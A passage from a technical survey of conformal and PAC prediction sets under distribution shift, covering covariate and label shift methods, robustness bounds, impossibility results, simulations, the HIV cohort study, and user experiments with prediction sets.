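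Double robustness is easier to achieve for the marginal guarantee. Yang and colleagues estimate the threshold at which the target error equals ε, without adding a margin for an unlucky calibration set. Their coverage bias is also a product of two estimation errors, so average coverage approaches 1 − ε if either the weights or the conditional distribution is estimated well enough. They treat the target labels as missing data, where the chance that a label is missing depends only on the input.

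Yang and colleagues also have a PAC-type result, but the approximation is in the error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε plus an amount that approaches zero. Qiu and colleagues point out that the error of such a method can often slightly exceed ε, while their own method is usually slightly conservative. However, the prediction sets of Yang and colleagues are generally smaller.

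### Simulations

Qiu and colleagues tested PredSet-1Step on artificial data with three labels and ε = δ = 0.05. The main simulation had 20 input variables, two of which were on average half as large on the target, giving a maximum weight of 4. They generated 200 data sets at each total sample size of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, with each data set split about equally between source and target. They measured how often the true error stayed within 5%, which should happen for at least 95% of data sets.

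PredSet-1Step came close to 95% with 2,000 or more examples. So did PredSet-TMLE, a variant that adjusts ê_τ until the correction is zero, which normally keeps the estimated error between 0 and 1. The alternatives did worse:

- Using only the estimated miss rates or only the estimated weights gave less than 90% confidence, even with 4,000 examples.
- Weighted conformal prediction exceeded the error limit much too often, as one would expect from a method with only a marginal guarantee.
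- The uncorrected binomial rule got worse as the sample grew, because it settled more firmly on the source threshold, which was too high for the target.
- Rejection sampling with estimated weights and a one-step correction was much worse than the other methods up to 2,000 examples, though it seemed to approach 95% after that. Qiu and colleagues prove that its error estimate always has a larger variance in large samples than the one in PredSet-1Step.

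A second simulation, with three inputs and functions that the fitted models could not represent exactly, gave similar results. In a third, without any shift, PredSet-1Step performed about as well as the binomial rule with 2,000 or more examples. With 200 data sets, however, a measured rate near 95% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, so the simulations can detect large failures but can't confirm the exact confidence level. The shift, with a maximum weight of 4, is also mild compared with many in earlier sections.

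### The HIV study

The real data come from the South African cohort described earlier, which followed people without HIV in KwaZulu-Natal from 2004 to 2011. The task was to predict who would become infected in the peri-urban communities (the target), using labelled data from the urban and rural communities (the source). Qiu and colleagues knew the target outcomes but used them only to check coverage. They list 12,385 source and 5,136 target participants, more in total than the 16,667 they report for the whole cohort.

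For the main analysis, they made the shift more severe by keeping only the 1,418 target participants from communities where less than 15% received antiretroviral treatment. They trained the classifier on 10,967 source participants and used the other 1,418 for calibration. In the analysis of all target participants, 7,249 source participants were used for training and 5,136 for calibration. The required coverage was 95%, with 95% confidence. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

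| Method | Coverage, low-treatment communities | Threshold | Coverage, all peri-urban communities | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredSet-1Step | 95.98% (94.83–96.89%) | 0.095 | 94.08% (93.40–94.69%) | 0.190 |
| PredSet-TMLE | 95.42% (94.20–96.39%) | 0.100 | 93.81% (93.12–94.44%) | 0.200 |
| Binomial rule, no correction | 91.89% (90.35–93.20%) | 0.195 | 93.03% (92.30–93.59%) | 0.227 |

In the low-treatment communities, the correction raised coverage by about four points by lowering the estimated risk at which "will become infected" is added to a person's set from 19.5% to 9.5%. A set with both labels doesn't tell a doctor whether the person will become infected, and because the reported results don't include set sizes, it isn't clear how many people received one.

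In the full target population, all three methods fell short, with confidence intervals entirely below 95%. An unlucky calibration set could explain this, since the guarantee allows failure 5% of the time even with unlimited data. The two corrected methods used the same data, so their failures are not independent evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the covariate shift assumption may not hold exactly, and that adding more variables that predict infection might improve coverage. They also suggest that the correction made less difference here because the variables that changed most, wealth and community HIV prevalence, may not have strongly affected infection risk, so the best thresholds for source and target were probably similar.

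All the inputs in this study were categorical, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply. But with six variables and at most 5,136 source participants for calibration, many combinations of categories would have had too few examples to calibrate separately.

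## What if the relation between inputs and labels also changes?

Qiu and colleagues suspected that covariate shift did not hold exactly in the HIV study. Unlabelled target inputs could not have shown whether it did, because they only provide information about q(x). Covariate shift is an assumption about q(y | x), and any q(y | x) is compatible with any q(x). For example, a bank can see from new loan applications that incomes have fallen, but not whether applicants with a given income have become more likely to default.

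A user without target labels therefore has to assume some link between the source and target distributions. The assumption can be specific, such as label shift, or loose, such as a limit on the size of the shift.

### Label shift

Under label shift, only the label frequencies change, so the importance weights belong to classes instead of inputs: w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

Si, Park and colleagues (2024), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, estimate these weights from the classifier's own mistakes. Let c_ij be the probability, on the source, that the classifier predicts label i and the true label is j. These numbers form the confusion matrix. Since the inputs within each class have not changed, the classifier predicts i equally often for members of class j on both distributions. The share of target inputs that it labels i is therefore

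q_i = Σ c_ij · w(j), summed over all labels j

The user can estimate every c_ij from labelled source data and every q_i from unlabelled target inputs. This leaves K equations for K unknown weights.

For example, suppose 20% of a clinic's source patients have flu. The classifier predicts flu for 90% of them and for 10% of the others. On the target, it predicts flu for half of all patients. The equations are

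0.18 · w(flu) + 0.08 · w(other) = 0.50

0.02 · w(flu) + 0.72 · w(other) = 0.50

Gaussian elimination subtracts a ninth of the first equation from the second, which removes w(flu) and leaves 0.711 · w(other) = 0.444. So w(other) is 0.625, w(flu) is 2.5, and half of the target patients have flu.

This conclusion depends on the label shift assumption. Suppose instead that covariate shift holds and the classifier's prediction is the only input. Then, as on the source, 69% of patients with a flu prediction have flu, as do 2.7% of the rest. The same data now imply that 36% of target patients have flu, rather than the 50% implied under label shift. Label shift requires the share of flu predictions to lie between 10% and 90%, so unlabelled inputs can occasionally refute it, but a share inside that range doesn't confirm it.

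### Carrying the uncertainty through the equations

The estimated confusion matrix and target shares both contain sampling error. Si and colleagues account for it as follows:

1. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each of the K² entries of the confusion matrix and each of the K target shares.
2. Run Gaussian elimination on the intervals. At each subtraction or division, combine the endpoints that give the lowest possible result, then those that give the highest.
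3. Read off an interval for each class weight, and set b to the highest upper limit.
4. Apply rejection sampling as in PS-W, with the upper weight for misses and the lower weight for hits.

The method divides δ equally among the K(K + 1) intervals and the final choice of threshold.

With 10,000 source patients, 10,000 target patients and δ = 0.05, the intervals for the four matrix entries in the flu example are 0.170–0.191, 0.073–0.088, 0.016–0.024 and 0.708–0.732. Each target share lies between 0.487 and 0.513. After elimination, w(other) is between 0.57 and 0.68, and w(flu) is between 2.24 and 2.78.

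A threshold that misses 12% of flu patients and 2% of the others has an error of 4% on the source and 7% on the target. In the worst case that the intervals allow, rejection sampling keeps about 3,300 examples, of which 279 are misses, an apparent error of 8.4%. The Clopper-Pearson bound is 9.7%, which is below ε = 0.1, so the method accepts the threshold. A threshold that misses 35% of flu patients and 3% of the others has a target error of 19%, but the uncorrected binomial rule would usually accept it because its source error is 9.4%.

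Label shift involves only K weights, so the guarantee doesn't need an unmeasurable allowance like E in PS-W. But it requires that every target class also occurs in the source and that the confusion matrix is invertible. For instance, a classifier that predicts flu equally often for both groups provides no information about their frequencies. The lower limits on the diagonal entries must also stay positive throughout the elimination, or the algorithm returns no predictor.

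That last condition rules out problems with very many labels. With 1,000 equally common labels, 50,000 calibration images and δ = 0.0005, a confusion that never occurs still has an upper limit of about 0.0004, while the diagonal entries are at most about 0.001. The first elimination step would produce a negative lower limit on the diagonal, even for a perfect classifier.

### Experiments with label shift

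Si and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with δ = 0.0005 and 100 repetitions. An earlier version of the paper, which Si, Park and colleagues (2023) released under the same title, adds Entity-13, a regrouping of ImageNet into 13 broad classes. The last column compares the average set size with that of calibration at ε/b, the only other method in the main comparison with a PAC guarantee:

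| Dataset | Labels | Share of the label that grew most | Maximum weight | ε | Sets compared with calibration at ε/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC Heart (survey data), small shift | 2 | 6% to 8.7% | 1.5 | 0.1 | smaller |
| CDC Heart, large shift | 2 | 6% to 36.4% | 6.1 | 0.1 | smaller |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), small shift | 10 | 10% to 11.8% | 1.2 | 0.1 | similar |
| CIFAR-10, large shift | 10 | 10% to 40% | 4.0 | 0.1 | much smaller |
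| AG News (articles) | 4 | 7.7% to 62.5% | 8.1 | 0.05 | smaller |
| ChestX-ray | 6 | 4.5% to 44.5% | 9.9 | 0.3 | smaller |
| Entity-13 | 13 | 7.7% to 43.7% | 5.7 | 0.1 | smaller |

The method's error stayed below ε in every experiment. Rejection sampling with point estimates of the weights exceeded ε on several datasets, including CDC Heart and ChestX-ray, so the intervals around the weights were needed. For the small shift on CIFAR-10, the method was conservative mostly because of uncertainty about the weights, which were all close to 1.

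Si and colleagues created these shifts by resampling each dataset with chosen label frequencies, so the label shift assumption held by construction. The experiments test how the method handles sampling error, but not what happens when a disease also starts to look different.

The sets could probably be smaller too. Unlike covariate shift, label shift changes the best ranking of labels, because q(y | x) is proportional to w(y) · p(y | x). In the flu example, a patient with a 30% chance of flu under the source distribution has a 63% chance under the target. Si and colleagues keep the original scores and change only the threshold. A user could multiply the scores by class weights estimated on separate data and then calibrate as before.

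Another method calibrates a separate threshold for each class on the source and needs no target inputs. Label shift doesn't change the error within a class, so if that error is at most ε for every class, the overall error is at most ε for any mix of classes. In the 2023 version, this method gave larger sets than the weighted method on CDC Heart because it protects against every possible mix, not just the one that occurred.

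### Protecting against every shift up to a given size

A user who can't say what kind of shift to expect may still be willing to limit its size. One suitable measure is the chi-squared divergence from earlier, now applied to inputs and labels together. Let w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y), and suppose that the source average of (w(x, y) − 1)² is at most ρ. For any set predictor, the weighting identity gives

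error_Q − error_P = E_P [ (w(x, y) − 1) · (miss − error_P) ]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the square root of the product of the two factors' mean squares. Therefore

error_Q ≤ error_P + √( ρ · error_P · (1 − error_P) )

To keep the target error below 10%, the source error must be below 7.4% for ρ = 0.01, 2.7% for ρ = 0.2 and 0.85% for ρ = 1. Running the binomial rule on source data at that stricter level gives a PAC guarantee for every target in the neighbourhood, however the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

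Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues developed this approach in *Robust Validation* (2020) for f-divergences, a family of distances that includes chi-squared. Their guarantee is marginal. The user must choose both the distance and ρ, and can use unlabelled inputs only to rule out values of ρ that are too small. The divergence between the two input distributions is a lower bound on the full divergence, which may be much larger if the relation between inputs and labels has also changed.

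The drawback is that the sets must allow for the worst target in the neighbourhood, where the extra probability falls exactly on the examples that the predictor misses. Real shifts are rarely this unfavourable. In the rare-subgroup example, ρ is 0.2, so the user would calibrate at a 2.7% error rate to guarantee 10%. But the shift moves only 1% of the probability, so subtracting the total variation distance would allow calibration at about 9%.

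Another option is to protect against a shift to any distribution on a known list. Suppose a company has labelled calibration data from five hospitals and doesn't know which hospital's data a future patient will resemble. It can run the binomial rule separately for each hospital and use the lowest of the five thresholds for every patient.

The guarantee needs no union bound over the hospitals. Let τ*_j be the highest threshold with an error of at most ε at hospital j, and let h be the hospital where τ*_j is lowest. The company's threshold can be too high for some hospital only if it is above τ*_h. The threshold calibrated at h is at least as high as the company's, so it would also have to be above τ*_h, which happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee covers all five hospitals at once and every mixture of their patients, but not a sixth hospital with patients unlike any of theirs. One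 difficult hospital also lowers the threshold for all the others, which makes their prediction sets larger.

### Two targets that look the same

Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to guarantee useful prediction sets if nothing is assumed about how the source and target are linked. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* by constructing two target distributions that no method can tell apart from such data. Their guarantee requires an error of at most ε within every class, which is stricter than a limit on the average error.

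Suppose 10% of the target images are blurry, and the classifier gives "tumour" a low score on all of them. Another 5% are sharp images that do show tumours. Consider two possible targets:

- On the first target, none of the blurry images show tumours. The threshold for "tumour" needs to suit only the sharp images, so it can be high.
- On the second target, all of the blurry images show tumours. Tumours then make up 15% of the images, and two thirds of them are blurry, so the threshold has to be much lower.

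The source data and the unlabelled target images are the same in both cases, so any method without target labels returns the same sets. With ε = 0.1, a method that is valid on the second target may miss at most a tenth of the tumours, or 1.5% of all images, so it must include "tumour" for at least 85% of the blurry images. None of those inclusions is needed on the first target, where the sets therefore contain at least 0.085 unnecessary labels per image on average. Unlimited source labels and target images would not change this, nor would randomised sets.

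A similar argument shows how large the sets must be to control the average error. Suppose every target input has the same true label, and the user doesn't know which. The observable data are identical for every choice of label, so a PAC method that is valid for all of them must include each label at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε) of the time. With 1,000 labels and ε = δ = 0.05, the sets must again contain at least 902.5 labels on average. For arbitrary covariate shifts, this limit required continuous inputs, but when the labels can change freely, it applies even if the only inputs are "easy" and "hard".

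Han and colleagues note that their result doesn't contradict the methods for covariate shift or label shift, because the assumptions behind those methods rule out one or both of the targets.

### What a labelled target sample costs

A user who can label some target examples can control the average error under any shift by applying the ordinary binomial rule directly to those examples. The minimum is still 29 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

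Controlling the error in every class takes many more. The target audit of Han and colleagues runs the binomial rule once per class, on labelled target examples of that class, with failure probability δ/(2K). If a class has too few examples to support a threshold, the audit includes its label in every set. The guarantee then still holds, but the sets provide no information about that class. The minimum for a usable threshold is the smallest m with

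(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ/(2K)

With 100 classes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 79 labels per class, or 7,900 in total. The number per class grows slowly with K, reaching 101 for 1,000 classes.

As with the ordinary rule, the sets may be very large at the minimum. Suppose the user wants the coverage of every class to lie between 1 − ε and 1 − ε + η. Han and colleagues show that a number of labels per class of order

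ln(K/δ) / η²

is sufficient. In the example with 100 classes, their simple formula gives about 6,600 labels per class for η = 0.05, while the exact beta distribution brings this down to about 1,350.

They also prove that the total must grow as K ln K/η² for a fixed δ, at least for methods that set one threshold per class and fix the number of labels per class in advance. The proof groups the classes into pairs whose score distributions are slightly tilted in opposite directions, and the method must determine the direction for each pair. With n labels, the chance of getting one pair wrong shrinks roughly as exp(−Cη²n) for some constant C. The method must get all of the about K/2 pairs right, so n has to grow with ln K.

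These counts assume that the user can request examples of a given class. If target examples arrive at random instead, rare classes determine how many must be labeled. Han and colleagues simulated a problem with 345 classes, where each class needed 91 labels. They drew 345 × 91 examples, or 31,395, from a population in which the class probabilities varied by a factor of up to ten. On average, 59% of the classes still had no usable threshold.

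### Results on actions and images

Han and colleagues then measured how badly source calibration fails under real and synthetic shifts. The action-recognition tests used NTU-60, a collection of recordings of 60 human actions. The target was new people, new camera angles, or another dataset called N-UCLA that used a different sensor. The image tests included corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs and moves from clip art or sketches to photographs. All methods aimed for 90% coverage. In each cell, the value before the slash is for a single source threshold and the value after it is for a separate source threshold per class:

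| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Coverage in the weakest tenth of classes | Coverage in the worst class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60, new people | 60 | 88.1% / 88.1% | 73.5% / 81.0% | 69.9% / 77.2% | 3.85 / 4.74 |
| NTU-60, new angles | 60 | 92.4% / 92.8% | 82.6% / 89.7% | 80.3% / 87.5% | 4.17 / 5.21 |
| NTU-60 to N-UCLA | 5 | 50.1% / 49.4% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.72 / 0.75 |
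| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 100 | 83.8% / 82.4% | 56.4% / 70.6% | 38.7% / 66.9% | 2.56 / 3.61 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% / 97.4% | 81.5% / 89.3% | 19.2% / 86.4% | 1.56 / 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% / 94.5% | 86.9% / 78.0% | 45.6% / 61.7% | 4.88 / 13.93 |

On Office-Home, average coverage was 98%, but the sets included one class only 19% of the time. Separate thresholds fixed most of that problem but did not help on N-UCLA. On DomainNet, they nearly tripled the set size and still lowered coverage in the weakest tenth of classes. A user could not have predicted from the source thresholds alone which of these outcomes would occur.

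For the new people in NTU-60, target labels helped only when there were enough of them. With 19 labels per class, a separate marginal rule for each class did worse in the weakest tenth than source calibration, and it overtook source calibration at about 42. The PAC audit gave usable thresholds starting at 74 labels per class. Its sets were 4.4 times as large as the marginal rule's with 79 labels per class, and still 2.25 times as large with 149, which is almost 9,000 labels in total. The audit's sets are larger because it gives a 95% guarantee for all 60 classes at once.

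### Using predictions in place of labels

When target labels are unavailable, some methods use the classifier's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, instead. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) analyses calibration on these pseudo-labels.

A label's score is its margin, which is its raw network output minus the highest output among the other labels. The predicted label always has the highest score for its input, so pseudo-labels inflate the scores and make the threshold too high. Pseudo-label margins are never negative, while every other label has a margin of zero or less. Apart from ties, the resulting sets therefore contain at most one label, and coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

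Siahkali and colleagues prove that average coverage on the target is at least

1 − ε − R − L · ρ

R is the average source loss, which counts 1 for a wrong prediction and between 0 and 1 for a correct one with a margin below 1. L limits how fast the margin changes with the input, and ρ now limits how far the inputs of each class have moved. The result assumes label frequencies are unchanged. It is a marginal guarantee at a lower level than requested. The user can't measure ρ without target labels.

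To counter the optimism, their method replaces the pseudo-label with a random label wherever the classifier is uncertain. This lowers the threshold. The user tunes the cut-off for uncertainty on labelled source data and then applies it to the target. They prove that coverage is never lower than with plain pseudo-labels, but not that it reaches 1 − ε. These are results for a requested coverage of 80%, on images with altered appearance and added noise:

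| Dataset and noise level | Source calibration | Plain pseudo-labels | Partly random pseudo-labels | True target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9%, 0.41 labels | 33.4%, 0.80 labels | 52.5%, 2.27 labels | 80.3%, 5.52 labels |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5%, 0.86 labels | 49.5%, 0.80 labels | 90.9%, 3.84 labels | 79.8%, 2.34 labels |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0%, 0.83 labels | 29.1%, 0.79 labels | 78.4%, 4.84 labels | 80.0%, 5.06 labels |
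| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4%, 4.52 labels | 42.0%, 0.80 labels | 93.1%, 15.23 labels | 79.6%, 5.76 labels |

The partly random version did much better than plain pseudo-labels. But its coverage ranged from 52.5% to 93.1% for the same requested level, and a user without target labels couldn't tell what coverage they were getting. On CIFAR-100, its sets were more than twice as large as necessary.

### Learning where the old classifier fails

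A small labelled target sample can also improve the scores. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this sample to train an audit model that predicts whether the old classifier's top label is correct. Training the audit model is easier than retraining the classifier.

With two labels, the audit model's output directly gives new label probabilities. If the old classifier predicts "tumour" and the audit model gives that prediction a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.7 for "tumour" and 0.3 for "no tumour". The method then calibrates these scores on the rest of the labelled target sample. It assumes that the labelled examples and future inputs come from the same target distribution, but assumes nothing about the shift.

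Zhou and colleagues prove a marginal guarantee. For this version, a user could also get a PAC guarantee by replacing the last step with the binomial rule, because the audit model is already fixed when calibration begins. Another version guarantees average coverage within groups of inputs that the audit model rates as more or less reliable.

One test of the method used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumour detection. The classifier was trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the target images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled target images, every method reached 90% average coverage, as expected when the calibration data come from the target. Standard conformal prediction fell well below 90% on images where the original classifier was unreliable. The audited versions came closer to 90% on those images, with sets of similar size. Retraining the classifier on the same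 few labels produced larger sets that hardly distinguished reliable images from unreliable ones.

The method has to split an already small sample, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train when labels are very scarce. The guarantee also covers only the target distribution the labels came from. In fraud detection, one of their motivating examples, criminals keep changing their tactics, so the user would need to label new cases and calibrate again.

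## How much larger do sets become as the guarantee gets stronger?

Almost every guarantee so far reduces the number of misses allowed on the calibration data, which lowers the threshold τ and adds labels to the prediction sets. We can therefore compare the guarantees by how many labels they add.

### From misses to labels

If a rule allows k misses among m calibration examples and the scores are continuous, the resulting predictor has an average error of

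ε′ = (k + 1)/(m + 1)

The gap ε − ε′ is the part of the error level that the user gives up in exchange for the guarantee. To see what it costs, suppose the scores are the true label probabilities. Lowering the threshold slightly lets in labels with a probability of about τ, and only a share τ of them are correct. Avoiding one miss therefore takes about 1/τ extra labels, so

extra labels per input ≈ (ε − ε′)/τ

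Reducing the error by one percentage point adds about 0.1 labels per input at τ = 0.1 and one label per input at τ = 0.01.

The factor 1/τ is the slope of the curve that plots average set size against error. A real classifier's scores are not exact probabilities, but a user can measure the slope on spare labelled data by lowering the threshold a little and dividing the number of labels added by the number of misses removed.

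### Eight guarantees compared

As an example, take a classifier whose sets contain two labels on average at 10% error and grow by about 0.7 labels each time the error is halved:

average set size at error e = 2 + ln(0.1/e)

On this curve the threshold equals the error, so the slope at 10% error is 10 labels per unit of error, or 0.1 labels per percentage point. The table shows how much each guarantee increases the average set size for 10,000 calibration examples and ε = 0.1. The last column gives the exact increase averaged over calibration sets, which for this curve is 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + … + 1/m − ln 10.

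| Guarantee | Misses allowed | Average error ε′ | Extra labels, from the slope | Extra labels, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 999 of 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PAC, δ = 0.05 | 950 of 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PAC, δ = 0.00001 | 873 of 10,000 | 8.7% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| PAC under covariate shift, b = 5, rejection sampling, δ = 0.05 | 177 of about 2,000 | 8.9% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| PAC under covariate shift, b = 5, calibration at ε/b, δ = 0.05 | 176 of 10,000 | 1.8% | 0.82 | 1.73 |
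| Marginal within each of 100 classes | 9 of 100 per class | 9.9% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| PAC within each class separately, δ = 0.05 | 4 of 100 per class | 5.0% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| PAC for all 100 classes at once, δ = 0.05 | 1 of 100 per class | 2.0% | 0.80 | 1.88 |

The rows for covariate shift assume that the target has the same curve as the source and that misses are unrelated to the weights. The rows for classes assume that every class has 100 examples and the same curve.

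With plenty of data, raising the confidence level barely enlarges the sets. Making δ 5,000 times smaller adds less than a tenth of a label to the average set, because the gap is roughly z√(ε(1 − ε)/m) and z only rises from 1.64 to 4.26.

How much a shift enlarges the sets depends on the method. Rejection sampling discards calibration examples, so the extra labels it adds disappear as the calibration set grows. Calibrating at ε/b lowers the allowed error level by four fifths regardless of the amount of data, which adds at least ln 5, or about 1.6, labels on this curve. The difference between the methods can be much larger with a real classifier. On the DomainNet sketches, sets averaged 142 labels with calibration at ε/b and 28 with rejection sampling.

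Requiring the guarantee for each class makes the sets larger because it divides the data among the classes. With only 100 examples per class, even raising the confidence by replacing δ with δ/100 adds more than one label. If each class had 10,000 examples, the simultaneous guarantee would allow about 900 misses per class and add only 0.1 labels in total.

### Where the slope misleads

The slope at ε estimates the increase in set size well for small reductions in error, but it gives less than half the actual increase when calibrating at ε/b. As the error falls, the threshold falls too, so avoiding each further miss takes more labels. The curve of set size against error is therefore convex, and its tangent at ε lies below it. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the same property for the shortest possible prediction intervals. If the scores are true probabilities, reducing the error from ε to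 ε′ increases set size by between (ε − ε′)/τ and (ε − ε′)/τ′, where τ is the old threshold and τ′ is the new one.

The approximation fails completely where the sets jump to nearly all labels, and the slope measured at 10% error can't be used to predict that jump. Suppose a classifier gives the true label a score of almost zero on 3% of inputs. Its sets may be small at 3.1% error, but at 2.9% the threshold has to drop almost to zero, so the sets include nearly every label.

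In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several language models debated exam questions with ten options, and conformal prediction turned their final probabilities into sets. The sets were informative at 90% and 95% coverage, but at 99% they often approached all ten options and grew from one round of debate to the next. Debate made the models more confident, including in their remaining mistakes, so the true answers to the questions they got wrong received lower scores. In mathematics, where accuracy was above 91%, the sets stayed at about three options through the early rounds because the models gave the true answer some probability even on the hardest calibration questions.

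### Guarantees for groups and for single inputs

The class guarantees in the table are forms of Mondrian conformal prediction, in which the user divides all possible pairs of input and label into groups before calibration and then chooses a threshold within each group. If the groups depend on the label, the method compares each candidate label with the threshold of the group it would belong to. At ε = 0.1, each group needs at least 9 examples to set its own threshold for the marginal guarantee and 29 for the PAC guarantee.

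The strongest demand of this kind is an error of at most ε for every individual input. If inputs are continuous, no useful method can promise this for all distributions. Vovk proved a version of this result in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman. The proof given by Angelopoulos and colleagues is short:

1. Take any distribution P with continuous inputs, any input x and any label y, even an absurd one. Change P slightly, so that with a tiny probability η it produces exactly the pair (x, y).
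2. P itself almost never produces exactly x. Under the changed distribution, the input x therefore always has the label y, and a valid method must include y in the set for x with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. The chance that any of the m calibration examples comes from the added pair is at most mη. Under P, the method must therefore include y with probability at least 1 − ε − mη. Since η can be as small as we like, this probability is at least 1 − ε.

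With 1,000 labels and ε = 0.1, the set for any input must contain at least 900 labels on average. This holds for every P with continuous inputs, even when a good classifier would almost never be wrong.

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, that the error be at most ε within every group that makes up at least a share s of the inputs. Calibrating at εs achieves this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, its error is at most ε. For s = 5% and ε = 0.1, calibrating at 0.5% makes the sets about three labels larger on the example curve. They proved that essentially no method does better for numerical labels and continuous inputs.

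The reason is that the groups can be arbitrary. When no input occurs twice, the photographs whose true label is an unlikely one can form a group, so a method that protects every large group must cover those unlikely labels too. Useful guarantees therefore apply only to groups named in advance, or to regions of a simple shape, such as all inputs within a certain distance of a point.

Other methods aim for coverage that is approximately right at each input. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides them into methods that change the score and methods that change the threshold. Localized conformal prediction changes the threshold by giving more weight to calibration examples near the new input. A randomised version keeps the marginal guarantee exact by centring the weights on a random point drawn near the new input.

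Min and colleagues bound the difference between actual and intended coverage by three errors, which come from estimating the score, having a finite calibration set, and calibrating on examples that don't match the input in question. Localized methods have to balance the last two, since using only very close examples reduces the mismatch but leaves fewer examples to calibrate on. These methods guarantee marginal coverage, and because the bound goes to zero under assumptions about the distribution, it is reasonable to hope that coverage is also even across inputs.

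### What a smaller set is worth to a person

The value of a smaller set depends on who uses it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One is an expert who recognises the true label whenever the set contains it, so only coverage matters. The other picks a label from the set at random, so adding a second label to a correct one halves the chance of being right. Real people fall somewhere between these extremes, and experiments can measure where.

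*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. The tasks were to recognise one of 20 objects in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choose one of ten emotions for a Reddit comment, and choose one of ten categories for a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set with about the same coverage as the top three.

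| Task | Average conformal set | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with top three | Accuracy of the model's top guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 labels | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 labels | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 labels | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

The effects are gains in accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants, and all six are statistically significant. Since coverage was about equal, the advantage over the top three must come from the sets being smaller, varying in size, or both. The trial found no consistent gain in speed.

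A follow-up with 50 more people changed only set size. For the emotion task, a less efficient score raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels at the same intended coverage, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. With groups this small, that drop could easily be chance, but if it is real, the 1.7 extra labels from calibrating at ε/b would seriously reduce accuracy. The larger sets did harm mainly because fewer of them had a single label, and people were most accurate with single-label sets.

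In the trial's emotion and name tasks, people with conformal sets were less accurate than the model's top guess alone. The participants were not specialists, and a doctor may add more to a model's answer than they did. Still, a team that only wants accuracy should check whether people improve on the top guess before considering set size.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results from an experiment with 600 participants. Each labelled 16 ImageNet photographs with no predictions, the model's top guess, its top ten guesses, or a set calibrated for 95% coverage. On ordinary photographs, people with prediction sets did no better than people with the top guess or top ten, and sometimes did worse. On photographs with added blur, snow or frost, which is a covariate shift, the sets gave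 some advantage, especially when they were small. The experiment does not isolate the effect of set size, because the top-guess and top-ten displays also showed the model's probabilities, which were reliable on ordinary photographs but not on corrupted ones.

The two experiments used very different numbers of labels. Even a poor set is quick to read when there are only 10 or 20 possible labels, but in the second experiment about 5% of the ordinary test photographs had sets of more than 100 labels.

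People may also do better if they have to choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested this with noisy photographs and 16 labels. Some participants could pick only from the set, while others could also choose "Other" and name a different label. Success was more likely with smaller sets, and the people restricted to the set did better overall. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that when people may leave the set, good results depend on whether they know when to do so.

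Under this restriction, the person is always wrong when the set misses the true label, so accuracy is the coverage multiplied by the person's success rate when the set contains the true label. Suppose that success rate is 80% with the sets for 95% coverage and 88% with the smaller sets for 90% coverage. Accuracy is then 76% at 95% coverage and about 79% at 90% coverage, so the weaker guarantee gives better decisions. A team can look for the best ε by testing several values with its own users.

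Stronger guarantees for groups can also make the benefits of prediction sets less equal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran randomised trials on three tasks and measured how much the sets improved human accuracy in each group. The gains were uneven with ordinary marginal sets and more uneven with sets that had equal coverage in every group. Equal coverage requires larger sets for groups that the model finds hard and allows smaller ones for easy groups, so accuracy improves most for the groups that need the least help. They recommend equal set sizes instead. This recommendation is based on accuracy gains, so someone who needs to limit misses within each group still needs the group guarantee.

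Experts may also disagree with the extra labels. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for cervical cell images with the labels that several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely.

### When to abstain

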